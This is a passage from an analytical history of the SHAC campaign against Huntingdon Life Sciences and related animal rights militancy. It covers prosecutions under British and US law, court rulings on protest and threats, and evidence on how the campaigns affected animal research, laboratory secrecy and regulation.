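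Blackmail charges had practical advantages over charges under SOCPA. Blackmail carries up to 14 years in prison, and it was a crime throughout the campaign, whereas sections 145 and 146 of SOCPA did not apply to anything done before July 2005. For a conspiracy charge, the prosecution also had to prove an agreement to threaten companies, but not who had lit each fire.

In January 2009 a judge at Winchester Crown Court sentenced Heather Nicholson, who had stood trial, to eleven years in prison, and Greg and Natasha Avery, who had pleaded guilty, to nine years each. Four other activists received between four and eight years. Nicholson's and the Averys' sentences were much longer than the three years Ronnie Lee received in 1975, but close to the ten years he received in 1987.

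### The American law of 1992 and the SHAC trial

In the United States, Huntingdon's backer Stephens sued the campaigners in 2001, and Huntingdon joined the suit that April. They used a racketeering law that Congress had written for organised crime, and asked for damages and an order to stop the threats. The defendants included SHAC and several other animal rights groups.

Prosecutors already had a special law for attacks on laboratories. Congress had passed the Animal Enterprise Protection Act in 1992, five years after the fire at Davis.

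According to the notes to the U.S. Code section *Force, violence, and threats involving animal enterprises*, the 1992 version of the law punished people who physically disrupted an "animal enterprise", such as a laboratory, by stealing or damaging its property, if the economic damage exceeded $10,000. The basic penalty was up to a year in prison. In 2002 Congress removed the $10,000 threshold from the basic offence and added a scale of heavier penalties. The law still protected only the animal enterprise's property, although SHAC mostly targeted other companies.

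Prosecutors charged SHAC's American branch and six of its activists with conspiring to break the 1992 Act, as amended in 2002. They also charged some with interstate stalking and some with using telecommunications to harass people. In March 2006, after a three-week trial, a jury convicted all the defendants on every count. That September the judge sentenced Kevin Kjonaas, who ran the branch, to six years. The other activists received sentences ranging from one year to four years and four months, and the court ordered restitution of $1,000,001. Congress passed its wider law two months later, so it did not apply to this case.

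The activists appealed, arguing that the First Amendment protected their website. A federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the convictions by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009). The judges applied two established limits on free speech. The government may punish incitement, meaning speech directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. It may also punish a "true threat", which courts distinguish from political exaggeration by considering the context and how listeners react.

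Much of SHAC's material was protected under these tests. The judges found that SHAC could lawfully use its website to report past crimes and to help organise demonstrations at people's homes within the limits set by injunctions. It could also reprint a list of "Top 20 Terror Tactics", because the earliest crime that prosecutors linked to the list came more than three weeks after it was posted. A speech by Kjonaas praising violent methods was also protected.

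The court found that other SHAC material was not protected speech because it incited imminent crime. SHAC had told supporters to overload companies' computers and phones at a set time, and an email about one such action said that "participation is mandatory". These attacks crashed Huntingdon's systems twice, costing $400,000 in lost business and $65,000 in repairs and equipment.

The judges also found that SHAC made true threats by using earlier attacks to frighten new targets. Protesters carried photographs of Brian Cass's injuries. The website published the names of an insurance executive's children and their school, and she later received an email asking how she would feel if someone cut open her son. SHAC regularly denied any connection with illegal acts, but protests against a company stopped once SHAC's leaders had written confirmation that it had stopped doing business with Huntingdon.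 The judges thought this strongly suggested that the leaders controlled the campaign.

Joshua Harper's case is the most troubling for lawful campaigners. The appeals court majority accepted that his conduct had not been illegal and that punishing him for his political speeches alone would be unconstitutional. It upheld his conviction because a jury could treat the speeches, along with his work for SHAC in Seattle, as evidence that he had joined the conspiracy. He received a three-year sentence.

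Judge Fisher dissented in the case, agreeing that the evidence supported the stalking and harassment convictions but not those under the 1992 Act. He would have overturned the latter because the law required a plan to disrupt Huntingdon physically and damage its property, and most of the evidence concerned banks, insurers and their staff. The majority replied that the attacks on these partners were evidence of a plan against Huntingdon. Fisher had the better argument about the wording, because Congress had not yet protected such partners, although the crashed computers did belong to Huntingdon.

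### How Congress widened the law in 2006

The *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006), or AETA, closed the gap that Fisher later described. A person breaks it by using interstate travel or communications to damage or interfere with an animal enterprise and, in connection with that purpose, doing at least one of the following:

- intentionally damaging property that belongs to the enterprise, or to anyone with a connection to it
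- intentionally making someone reasonably fear death or serious injury, to themselves or to close family, through a course of threats, vandalism, trespass, harassment or intimidation
- conspiring or attempting to do either of these.

The revised law replaced "physical disruption" with "interfering" and covered banks and insurers as well as laboratories. Its definition of an animal enterprise is very wide, including farms, zoos, pet shops, rodeos and any business that sells animal products for profit.

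| Maximum prison term | Economic damage | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None, or up to $10,000 | No reasonable fear of serious injury or death |
| 5 years | More than $10,000, up to $100,000 | Reasonable fear of serious injury or death |
| 10 years | More than $100,000 | Substantial injury |
| 20 years | More than $1 million | Serious injury |
| Life | Any | Death |

Meeting the condition in either column is enough for the penalty in that row. Economic damage includes lost profits and extra costs, so a small act can lead to a long sentence. If someone did $5,000 of damage to a broker's office and the firm then spent $1.2 million on security, the maximum sentence could in principle be 20 years, even though nobody was hurt.

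Congress excluded losses from lawful boycotts and other lawful reactions to information about an animal enterprise. It also stated in the Act that it does not prohibit expression protected by the First Amendment, including peaceful picketing. Critics doubted that these provisions were enough, and the New York City Bar Association argued in its *Amicus Brief* (2013) that the word "terrorism" in the Act's title was enough by itself to deter lawful speech.

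### The 2006 Act in court

In an early AETA case, prosecutors in California charged Joseph Buddenberg and three other activists in 2009, but a judge dismissed the indictments. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Judge Dismisses Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act Indictments Against Activists*, written by lawyers for the defence, the alleged conduct included picketing, leafleting, chalking on the pavement and looking up researchers online.

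In October 2009, Judge Ronald Whyte rejected a challenge to the whole Act in a ruling reprinted by Georgetown Law. But in July 2010, he dismissed the charges in an *Order Dismissing Indictment Without Prejudice and Denying as Moot Other Pending Motions*. The indictment accused each activist of threats, vandalism, trespass, harassment or intimidation without describing what any of them had done. The alleged behaviour could range from crime to protected protest, and defendants need to know which acts they must answer for. The dismissal left prosecutors free to bring a more detailed indictment.

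Other activists tried to have the Act struck down before being charged under it. Sarahjane Blum and four others sued in 2011, saying that fear of prosecution had stopped them from protesting lawfully. One of them, Lauren Gazzola, had gone to prison in the SHAC case. In *Blum v. Holder* (2014), the First Circuit agreed with a lower court that they had no standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of concrete injury that entitles a person to sue. The government had never threatened to prosecute them under AETA, and its lawyers said the Act did not cover what they planned to do. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

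This ruling gave lawful campaigners some comfort, because the judges read the clause on expression as ruling out liability for protected speech that reduces a company's profits. But it also meant that people whom the law frightens into silence cannot challenge it without first speaking and risking prosecution.

Kevin Johnson and Tyler Lang could challenge the Act because prosecutors had charged them under it. In 2013 they released about 2,000 mink from an Illinois fur farm, poured caustic liquid on two vehicles and destroyed breeding records, causing between $120,000 and $200,000 of damage. They pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal. In *USA v. Kevin Johnson* (2017), three Seventh Circuit judges rejected all their arguments.

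The judges rejected the activists' argument that "personal property" could include profits, which would have made it a crime to reduce a fur farm's income by criticising it. The Act refers to property "including animals or records" that an enterprise uses, and these are physical things. "Economic damage" appears in the section on penalties but not in the definition of the offence. Prosecutors must therefore prove physical damage, or a threat to people, before lost profits can increase the sentence. This is the clearest protection the courts have given to boycotts and critical films.

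Johnson and Lang also argued that the Act was so broad that prosecutors could choose whom to pursue, and that they had chosen animal rights activists. The court answered that those activists might break this law more often than others. The court's answer does not settle whether enforcement has been fair, but Johnson and Lang's case was a poor test of that question because their own conduct was plainly illegal.

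Johnson and Lang's last objection was to the word "terrorism", since they had hurt nobody. The judges held that Congress had a rational basis for using it, because the Act also covers arson, bombings and death threats. They added that the label had few legal consequences beyond a review by a counter-terrorism official when the prison service decided where to hold a prisoner. Johnson was sentenced to three years and Lang to three months, according to Courthouse News. ALEC, a group that drafts bills for state legislators, proposed a model state law that would have gone further by creating a public register of offenders with their photographs and addresses. This model law, *The Animal and Ecological Terrorism Act (AETA)*, has the same initials as the federal Act but is a separate text.

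### Did repression end the campaign?

SHAC's organisers blamed the state for the campaign's end, and some research supports them. *Judicial opportunities and the death of SHAC* (Ellefsen, 2016) concludes that changes in the law, and in what it allowed activists to do, led the campaign to demobilise. Ellefsen, a Norwegian criminologist, also co-wrote the interview study of SHAC's organisers.

The timing only partly supports the idea that the government's response caused the decline. The police gained new powers in 2001 and 2003, but property damage was far higher in 2004 than in 2002. Protest in Britain began to fall in 2006, after SOCPA came into force and the police unit had started work. The arrests of May 2007 came too late to have started the decline, though they may well have made it permanent by removing the people who chose targets and ran the website. Huntingdon also left the stock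 market in 2009, and many organisers had come to think that they had neglected public opinion. With only one campaign to study, nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed.

Attacks on the European mainland, where British law could not easily reach activists, increased in 2009 while protest in Britain was falling. This is rough evidence that enforcement restrained activists where it applied. It also suggests that some of the pressure moved elsewhere, or that the long prison sentences made some activists angrier.

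*The Unintended Consequences of Escalated Repression* (Ellefsen, 2021) follows the conflict from 1999 to 2014 and finds that repression sometimes left the campaign's targets worse off, radicalised some activists and discouraged lawful protest, none of which the authorities wanted. *Relational dynamics of protest and protest policing* (Ellefsen, 2018) describes how campaigners, companies and the police kept adjusting to one another over five phases.

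The Marsh protest of 2002, held just beyond the reach of the new law on demonstrations at people's homes, is a small example of this. Limits on protest at Huntingdon's gates probably also gave campaigners a reason to go instead to its suppliers, whose managers were less prepared.

The measures affected lawful protest as well as militants, though this effect is harder to measure. Lawful and unlawful protest fell together in Britain. The law may have frightened peaceful campaigners, but SHAC's leaders had also organised much of the lawful protest, so it might have fallen because they were in prison.

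### Laboratories as national infrastructure

Britain's Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime to interfere, deliberately or recklessly, with "key national infrastructure" such as roads, railways and power stations. From 12 February 2026, regulations extended this protection to laboratories by adding the life sciences to the list. The maximum sentence is 12 months.

According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the new category covers infrastructure whose main purpose is pharmaceutical research, development or manufacturing. It also covers anything used for work licensed under the 1986 Act on animal experiments, including universities, contract research organisations and animal breeders.

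A minister told MPs that the industry was vital to the country (Hansard, 2025). In the Lords, the government said disruptive protest was undermining the nation's "health resilience", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. Ministers were thus defending medicine supplies as much as laboratory workers.

The new offence is broader than section 145 of SOCPA, which requires a crime or a tort and an intention to harm an animal research organisation. Under the 2023 Act, interference is itself a crime, and recklessness is enough. In *UK Government Seeks to Restrict Protests* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the wording vague and broad and warned that it could also affect protests about access to medicines.

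The 2023 Act describes "interference" as preventing infrastructure from being used "to any extent" for its purposes, including by significant delay. This leaves plenty of doubt about what counts, since a short blockade of one gate might qualify. The law firm Bates Wells, which advises campaigners, goes further and objects that nobody has defined the term.

Ministers made the change by regulation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend, so peers could not narrow it as they had narrowed the SOCPA bill in 2005. Ministers also did not have to show that a series of attacks had taken place, which section 149 would have required.

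Animal Aid, which says the regulations threaten peaceful advocacy, then asked the High Court to review them. Landmark Chambers' *High Court grants permission for judicial review challenge to Public Order regulations* reports that the court has allowed the case to proceed. There seems to be no judgment yet, and no reported prosecution under the life-science rules.

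## Did the campaigns change how research was done?

The campaigners wanted animal research to stop, but a laboratory under pressure can instead move its experiments elsewhere, hide and guard them, or treat the animals better. There is some evidence of each response, and the evidence of secrecy is by far the strongest.

### The yearly count of procedures

The number of animal experiments in Britain rose during SHAC's years. The Home Office was counting them long before the campaigns began, so its figures should show any large fall in research. In 1999, when SHAC began, scientists started about 2.66 million procedures, almost exactly as many as in 1998, according to Hansard (2000). In 2013, SHAC's last full year, they started 4.12 million, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals Great Britain 2013* (2014).

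Most of the increase came from genetically altered mice. If an animal is born with an altered gene that may cause it pain or harm, the Home Office counts the birth as a procedure, even if nobody experiments on the animal. The table separates this breeding from all other procedures.

| Year | All procedures | Breeding of altered animals | All other procedures | The campaign at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
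| 1995 | 2.71 million | 0.31 million | 2.40 million | Letter bombs; SHAC not yet founded |
| 2001 | 2.62 million | 0.77 million | 1.85 million | Huntingdon close to bankruptcy |
| 2003 | 2.79 million | 0.90 million | 1.89 million | SHAC's busiest period |
| 2013 | 4.12 million | 2.10 million | 2.02 million | SHAC's last full year |
| 2025 | 2.54 million | 1.22 million | 1.32 million | Eleven years after SHAC closed |

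Several of these figures are sums or differences of published numbers, and the last row is only roughly comparable with the others.

The fourth column is the fairer test of the campaign. These procedures fell by 22% between 1995 and 2005, to 1.87 million, and then rose to 2.27 million by 2008. This is weak evidence that SHAC reduced research. The rise did coincide with the arrests of SHAC's leaders, but the fall began four years before SHAC existed, and the number dropped again after 2008, when the campaign was collapsing. An earlier and larger fall, from 5.61 million experiments in 1971 to 3.11 million in 1986, is no better as evidence, because it began when the militant movement was at most a handful of people damaging hunt vehicles.

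Changes in how procedures are counted make long-term comparisons even harder. Until 1986 the Home Office counted "experiments", meaning procedures whose outcome was unknown. The 1986 Act covered a wider range of procedures, which raised the figures from 1987 onwards. In 2014 the Home Office switched from counting procedures that scientists had started to counting those they had completed, so some procedures appear in the figures for two years. It also introduced new categories that year, and its *User guide to annual statistics of scientific procedures on living animals* warns that some earlier data are not comparable.

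Events unrelated to animal rights also affected the yearly count of procedures. In 2001 an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease stopped researchers from moving farm animals, and in 2020 the Covid lockdowns closed laboratories. The Home Office names the economy and worldwide trends in science as general influences. Nobody knows how many procedures British scientists would have carried out without the campaigns, and the yearly count can't be used to work it out.

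### Dogs, monkeys and safety tests

The total might hide an effect on the animals and tests that campaigners cared about most. Scientists in Britain carried out 13,135 procedures on dogs, cats and primates in 2003, according to the Home Office's *Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals Great Britain 2003*, and about 5,200 in 2025. That is a fall of 60%, although procedures on dogs rose by 9% in 2025 and those on primates by 15%.

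Regulators required 88% of the procedures on primates and 73% of those on dogs in 2025, according to the Home Office. The number of these procedures therefore depends heavily on which tests regulators require and where drug companies choose to carry them out.

Safety testing, Huntingdon's main business, also shrank, from roughly 680,000 procedures in 1995 (25% of all procedures) to roughly 450,000 in 2003 (16%) and 375,000 in 2013. SHAC might have had some influence, because its method was to make safety testing expensive. But British laboratories had stopped testing cosmetics on animals before 1999, and the Home Office changed how it classified safety tests in 1999.

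The count covers only Great Britain, so a fall in it doesn't show whether research stopped or moved abroad. If a drug company moved a study from Cambridgeshire to New Jersey, the British figure would fall even if the study used the same number of animals.

### Cambridge abandons its primate centre

One British project certainly did stop. In 1998 the University of Cambridge proposed a centre for research on strokes, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. It would have held about 100 primates, making it the largest primate laboratory in Europe. The district council refused planning permission because the police objected, according to The Independent's *Cambridge research centre bid thwarted by protest fears*. The police expected demonstrations, and earlier ones had caused huge traffic jams in the city. In late 2003 John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, approved the plan despite this opposition.

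In January 2004 the university dropped the plan anyway. *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre* (Arthur 2004) reports that building and security had raised the estimated cost from £24 million to £32 million, while the university expected a £19 million deficit over the next two years. The university's financial watchdog had also complained that the planners never told it the centre would use primates.

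People disagreed at once about why Cambridge had scrapped its primate facility. Tony Minson, a pro-vice-chancellor, said the project had become unviable even without the cost of security, while Trevor Jones of the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, said security was the main reason, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Cambridge primate testing facility scrapped* (2004). Each had a motive for his version, since the university did not want to hand the activists a victory and the ABPI was lobbying for tougher laws. No one has published a breakdown of the extra £8 million, so the safest conclusion is that the threat of protest raised the cost of a project the university could already barely afford.

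Lawful opposition contributed to that threat. The demonstrations that worried the police mostly raised concerns about traffic and crowds, and two lawful groups, Animal Aid and the National Anti-Vivisection Society, had started legal proceedings against the centre that month. Cambridge is therefore a weak example of what sabotage can achieve alone.

It is also uncertain whether the research itself ended. *Primate centre 'was set to fail'* (Fazackerley, 2004) reports that Colin Blakemore, head of the Medical Research Council, a public funder of science, expected the science to survive the loss of the building. He thought the university should never have chosen such an exposed site, on the same road as Huntingdon. There was talk that the Wellcome Trust, the charity paying for the centre, would divide the money among less prominent projects at other universities. The trust's director said only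 that unspent money would return to general funds and that the trust would keep supporting primate research. Nobody seems to have traced what became of the planned experiments.

Evidence that research moved abroad is weaker. *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future*, an opinion article in The Transmitter, reports 23 government-backed monkey research facilities in China and seven national primate centres in the United States. But it attributes the difference to China's investment strategy and does not connect it with protest.

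### Oxford builds its laboratory two years late

Activists next turned to Oxford, where the university had begun building a new animal laboratory, the Biomedical Sciences Building, in 2003. They used SHAC's method and targeted the builders. In July 2004 the contractor, Montpellier, and the concrete supplier, RMC, pulled out after harassment and arson. Greg Avery of SHAC, which had joined forces with the Oxford group SPEAK, said that the world's biggest companies were "running shy" of the movement, according to Building's *University determined to press on with the project despite campaign by activists*.

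Construction stopped for 16 months. *Oxford resumes building animal lab* (Pincock, 2005) reports that in November 2004 the university won an injunction that kept named people and groups at least 50 yards from the site except during a weekly protest. The government then took over the cost of security, according to the BBC's *See inside the Oxford animal lab*, and builders returned in late 2005. The laboratory opened in November 2008, nearly two years late.

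The university had first estimated the cost at £18 million and did not release the final figure when the building opened. Tony Monaco, another pro-vice-chancellor, blamed the disruption for both the delay and the extra cost. He was speaking for the university, but the dates support his claim about the delay.

Oxford and Cambridge faced similar opponents within months of each other, but only Oxford got its building. At Oxford, the state stepped in after commercial firms had left, as it had in Huntingdon's rescue in 2001. At Cambridge, ministers had given public support and planning permission, but the university apparently still expected to pay most of the rising cost.

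The campaign against Oxford also delayed better conditions for the animals, which stayed in older rooms for nearly two years. The new building brought together about 130 projects from sites around the university, and about 98% of its animals were to be rodents. Laursen's *Oxford Cagey About New Animal Labs* reports that Sarah Wolfensohn, the university's head of veterinary services, expected the building to improve welfare because it had better ventilation and vets would no longer have to travel between sites. Monkeys would also have more social space. The university had its own reasons to praise the building, but on-site veterinary care is a real advantage.

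### The attacks on scientists in California

In the United States, militants pressured individual scientists. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), activists harassed Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist who experimented on monkeys, for about two years and visited his neighbours. In June 2006 someone tried to firebomb the home of his colleague Lynn Fairbanks, and the ALF claimed responsibility. That August Ringach sent the ALF an email headed "You win", promising to stop his animal experiments and asking activists to leave his family alone. A UCLA spokeswoman confirmed the email and mentioned that Ringach had small children (Erlandson, 2006, *Researcher vows to stop using animals*).

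The university said it would continue animal research, and the attacks continued too. Activists attacked or threatened at least seven UCLA researchers and staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling limits activists’ contact with scientists*, and firebombed a house owned by Edythe London, another professor. Attackers later burned the car of David Jentsch, a neuroscientist. The Foundation for Biomedical Research, which supports animal research, counted 36 incidents across the country in 2008, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Animal-rights activists get personal in wave of California attacks*. Of these, 21 were in California, up from four or five in each of the previous two years.

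Ringach is the only one of these scientists known to have given up animal work under pressure. His decision shows that intimidation can work on someone with a family to protect, and it may have encouraged the militants to try again. The research programme continued, because a university employs many scientists and can recruit others. In 2009 Ringach and Jentsch published a letter in a neuroscience journal urging colleagues to confront the threats.

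### What scientists told Nature in 2011

Single cases like Ringach's cannot show how many researchers changed course. In January 2011 the scientific journal *Nature* tried to find out. *Animal research* (Cressey, 2011) reports that the journal emailed about 20,000 biologists and invited more through its news alerts, promising anonymity and a chance to win £100 in shopping vouchers. After two weeks, 980 biomedical scientists had replied, 689 of whom experimented on animals.

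Of those 689, 169 (about a quarter) said that activists had negatively affected them or someone they knew. Only 26 of the 169 (15%) had changed the direction or practice of their research as a result, which is 4% of all 689 animal researchers.

Scientists' own ethical concerns had more effect than activists did. Of the same 689 scientists, 107 had at some time felt misgivings about the role of animals in their research, and 54 of them had changed what they were doing. Among the 291 respondents who did not work with animals, 84 said ethical concerns had influenced their choice of research, but only five said activists had.

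These figures have several weaknesses. Fewer than one in twenty of the people *Nature* emailed replied, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. The question about activists also covered anyone the respondent knew, so it overstates how many scientists were harassed themselves. The survey missed people who had left science because of threats, which would lower the figures. It included only 66 scientists in Britain, where SHAC had been most active. Of the 36 who used animals, 12 had been affected and one had changed course.

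Activists may also have caused some of the misgivings. A scientist who watched an undercover film or argued with a campaigner might later report a troubled conscience without mentioning activism, and the survey cannot separate these cases from misgivings that arose independently. It does suggest that persuasion, whatever its source, changed the work of about twice as many animal researchers as the trouble caused by activists did.

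### Were the animals treated better?

The misgivings that *Nature* recorded are one reason to think that criticism made research more humane. But *Nature* did not ask those 54 scientists exactly what they changed, and the official statistics don't show it either. The Home Office has recorded how much each animal suffered only since 2014, the year SHAC closed. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports that scientists rated 81% of procedures that year as mild or below the legal threshold for suffering, but no comparable figure exists for 1999.

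The clearest improvement that campaigners forced on a particular laboratory came in 1997, when the undercover film led the Home Office to impose sixteen conditions on Huntingdon. SHAC did not begin trying to frighten the company's partners until two years later. British scientists must now also follow the 3Rs, a duty that came about mostly through lobbying and legislation.

### How fear made laboratories secretive

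Militants used names and addresses to reach researchers, so researchers and their employers stopped giving out those details. When Oxford announced the opening of its laboratory to journalists in 2008, officials spent much of the event declining to answer questions. The university released statements from ten scientists who would work there, but only five gave their names. Some researchers had opposed the new building because they felt safer in the relative anonymity of their own departments.

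Fear also affected what scientists were willing to say. *Scientists share thoughts on animal research* (Ainsworth, 2006) reports a 2006 *Nature* poll of nearly 1,700 researchers, which found that pressure from the animal rights movement and others made it difficult to express opinions in public. Some found it hard even to say that most, but not all, animal experiments were essential. In the 2011 survey, nearly three-quarters agreed that polarised views made such nuanced opinions hard to voice. The public rarely heard researchers' doubts, though 93% of the animal researchers felt free to discuss their concerns with colleagues or superiors.

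Institutions also got into the habit of staying silent. Ringach and Jentsch (2009) wrote in *We Must Face the Threats* that universities and researchers had traditionally "opted to remain silent" about extremists. A Canadian interview study, *Perceptions of laboratory animal facility managers regarding institutional transparency*, found the same reasoning among facility managers. "The last thing we need is protesters out here," one said. But a second manager had seen less activism after a university released its inspection reports and animal numbers, and a third worried that taking visitors through four levels of security "makes you appear secretive".

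Secrecy may not even have kept information from determined opponents. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories*, by a veterinarian who worked at an American institution, describes how the institution turned journalists away and published little about its animals. Activists still got its inspection reports through public records laws and publicised the worst parts, so the policy mainly kept information from people who were only curious.

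### Public trust

By 2014 people in Britain had noticed how little organisations said about their research on animals. Asked to describe these organisations, 44% chose "secretive" and 8% chose "open", according to Jump's *Animal research*. Support for medical research on animals had fallen from 76% in 2010 to 66% in 2012, according to Faunalytics' *Views On The Use Of Animals In Scientific Research*.

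Public trust in animal research grew during the years when laboratories were most guarded, so the record does not support the claim that secrecy destroyed trust. The share of people who trusted scientists not to cause animals unnecessary suffering rose from 29% in 1999 to 45% in 2014, and the share who thought the rules were well enforced rose from 29% to 50%. Trust may have grown because the violence turned people against the activists, or because the 1997 scandal at Huntingdon was fading from memory. Secrecy probably left public support fragile, though, because most people knew little about the work. In 2014, 68% said they did not feel well informed.

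The fall in 2012 still alarmed research organisations, and in October that year more than 40 of them signed a declaration promising to be more open. Maggie Dallman, a senior scientist at Imperial College London, said at the time that past attacks had made some researchers afraid of what would happen if they spoke publicly, according to the college's *Researchers unite to open up about animal research*.

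### The Concordat on Openness

The declaration led to the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, a voluntary code that Understanding Animal Research launched in May 2014 with 72 signatories. Organisations that sign it promise to say when, how and why they use animals, communicate better with the media and the public, give people chances to learn about the research, and report on their progress every year.

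The research sector commissioned a public consultation, Ipsos MORI's *The public's view on openness and transparency in animal research* (2013), to help write the Concordat. Participants mainly wanted outsiders with an interest in animal welfare to scrutinise the laboratories. The Concordat does not commit its signatories to such scrutiny, so they decide for themselves how to present their work.

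Fear had helped to cause laboratories' secrecy, and the timing suggests that they opened up partly because the worst of the danger had passed. Courts had jailed SHAC's founders in 2009, and the campaign closed three months after the launch. *The Challenging Road towards a Unified Animal Research Network in Europe* attributes the fall in crime against animal research across Europe to better policing and a collapse in public support for extremists.

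Hobson and Cruddace (2025), in *Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in the UK Annual Report 2025*, give the latest results, which cover the year to May 2025. There were 129 signatories, of which 83 carried out research and the rest funded or supported it. Among all 129:

- 77 published the numbers and species of animals they used
- 75 had pictures of their animals, facilities or procedures online
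- 57 let outside visitors into their animal facilities
- 49 published how severe their procedures had been
- 20 published minutes of their ethics committees
- six gave journalists access to their animal facilities.

This is a large change from Oxford's press conference in 2008. Signatories reported the figures themselves in a survey by an organisation that defends animal research, but anyone can check a university's website. The signatories include 55 universities and only four contract research organisations, so the Concordat has changed universities more than companies like Huntingdon.

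Openness had not made laboratories seem less secretive by 2016. *Public attitudes to animal research in 2016* reported that 44% of people thought they were secretive, compared with 42% two years earlier. Two years may have been too short for opinions to change, and a website reaches only people who look for it.

Hobson and Cruddace write that activism against animal research is rising again but does not seem to have affected most signatories' work on openness. Their members now complain more about a lack of time and money and about cautious senior staff, and find it difficult to discuss the limitations of animal experiments.

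Laboratory staff still feel some of the old pressure. McGlacken and Hobson-West (2024), in *Between animal research and animal welfare*, analysed interviews with 33 of the veterinarians whom British law requires laboratories to appoint. "Before I used to lie about what I did all the time," said one, who no longer felt the need, though strangers and other vets still reacted with horror. Another told people that he was against animal testing and did the job because regulations required the tests. McGlacken and Hobson-West argue that openness should include letting staff express this kind of doubt.

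## Did the campaigns change the rules on animal experiments?

British laboratories have veterinarians because of a 1986 law that moderate critics had wanted for two decades. Campaigners in Britain and the United States have also changed the rules in other ways, mostly by exposing a particular laboratory or by getting officials to use powers they already had. Officials often had their own reasons to act, so a campaign may not have caused the new rule that followed it.

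### Two American laboratories and the reforms of 1985

In 1981 Alex Pacheco, who had helped found PETA the year before, began volunteering at the Institute for Behavioral Research in Silver Spring, Maryland. The psychologist Edward Taub kept 17 macaques there and had cut the sensory nerves to some of their limbs to learn whether the animals could still use those limbs. Pacheco photographed the monkeys in filthy cages and brought sympathetic scientists in at night to see them. That September the police raided the laboratory, the first such raid in the United States. Taub said that Pacheco had staged some of the photographs.

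Prosecutors charged Taub with 17 counts of cruelty and six of failing to provide proper veterinary care. He was convicted on six counts, but none of the convictions survived his appeals. Maryland's highest court held in 1983 that the state's cruelty law did not apply to federally funded research. The ruling strengthened the case for reform, because it meant that only Congress could protect these animals. The federal Animal Welfare Act of 1966 covered how laboratories bought, moved and housed dogs, monkeys and a few other species, but it left the experiments almost entirely to the scientists.

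On 28 May 1984 members of the ALF broke into a head-injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania and stole about 60 hours of recordings. The researchers had filmed themselves injuring the brains of baboons with a hydraulic device, to study the kind of damage people suffer in car crashes. The ALF gave the tapes to PETA, which cut them into a 26-minute film, *Unnecessary Fuss*, and sent it to journalists and to Congress. The federal official responsible for animal welfare in government-funded research later wrote that the film had grossly overstated the laboratory's faults, but his office found serious violations. In July 1985 protesters occupied offices at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. After four days the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, suspended the laboratory's funding.

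That December, Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act. Research institutions had to set up committees, each including a veterinarian and at least one outsider, to inspect laboratories and review how researchers dealt with animals' pain. Researchers had to consider alternatives to painful procedures. Institutions had to give dogs exercise and primates an environment that promoted their "psychological well-being". A law passed a month earlier required similar committees wherever federal health agencies paid for research. It also covered rats and mice, which regulators had left out of the Animal Welfare Act.

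Congress might have passed these reforms without the Pennsylvania tapes. Senator Robert Dole had introduced a version of the main one in 1983, a year before the break-in, and welfare groups were already lobbying for it. There is stronger evidence that Silver Spring made a difference, since a House subcommittee held hearings on laboratory animals within weeks of the police raid. But some members of Congress had proposed bills on the subject even before the raid. The two scandals most likely led Congress to act sooner and more firmly than it would have otherwise, though the evidence for this is mainly the timing.

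The Pennsylvania case combined lawful and unlawful routes to reform. The ALF committed the burglary, an organisation that operated openly made the film, protesters trespassed, and a cabinet secretary then used her ordinary powers. Without the burglary there would have been no film, because the university was very unlikely to release the tapes itself.

Still, officials could check what the tapes showed, since the researchers had recorded them. The fire at the Davis laboratory three years later gave officials no evidence about animal welfare, and Congress responded to such attacks with the 1992 law that protected laboratories. One raid and one fire are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that the Pennsylvania break-in helped the animals through the evidence it produced rather than the fear it caused.

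### How reformers shaped Britain's 1986 Act

British reformers had to wait much longer. In 1965 a government committee recommended tightening the 1876 law, but ministers did not act on its main proposals. Public interest grew after 1975, when a Sunday newspaper published photographs of laboratory beagles forced to smoke cigarettes.

The reformers included Douglas Houghton, a former Labour cabinet minister, and Clive Hollands, who ran an anti-vivisection society in Scotland but was willing to negotiate. They set up the Committee for the Reform of Animal Experimentation. In 1983 the committee, the British Veterinary Association and FRAME, a charity that promotes alternatives to animal tests, sent the Home Office a joint set of proposals. This suited the government, which could discuss detailed rules with veterinarians and scientists instead of arguing over whether to allow animal research at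 all. Much of what the three groups proposed appeared in the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986.

The most important change required the home secretary to weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit before licensing a project. A study that caused monkeys severe pain could now be refused if it tested a shampoo but licensed if it sought a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Applicants also had to show that they had properly considered methods without animals. The Act sets no scale for comparing harm with benefit, so much depends on the judgement of Home Office inspectors.

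Abolitionists mostly opposed the Act, and some called it a "vivisectors' charter". Several of their societies, including the BUAV, campaigned jointly for Parliament to ban certain experiments outright, such as tests of cosmetics, tobacco, alcohol and weapons, but Parliament refused. The abolitionists had a point, because a scientist who met the conditions could get a licence for very painful work.

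But the Act also gave ministers the power to stop licensing whole categories of experiment, and in 1997 and 1998 they used it to end tests of cosmetics, tobacco and alcohol products. They also ruled out experiments on great apes, although British scientists were not doing any. The BUAV persuaded ministers to abolish the oral LD50 test, which measures the dose that kills half the animals. So abolitionists won several of their demands through a law they had opposed.

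Britain would probably have had a new law by the end of the 1980s anyway. The Conservatives had promised one in their 1979 manifesto, and a European directive of November 1986 required member states to regulate animal experiments within three years. The reformers' influence is clearer in the contents of the Act. It closely resembles their 1983 proposals, and it requires the government to weigh harm against benefit in a way the directive did not. This is good evidence that negotiation shaped the law, though the veterinarians and scientists who took part also wanted a system that would let research continue.

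### Did the SHAC years produce any rule in animals' favour?

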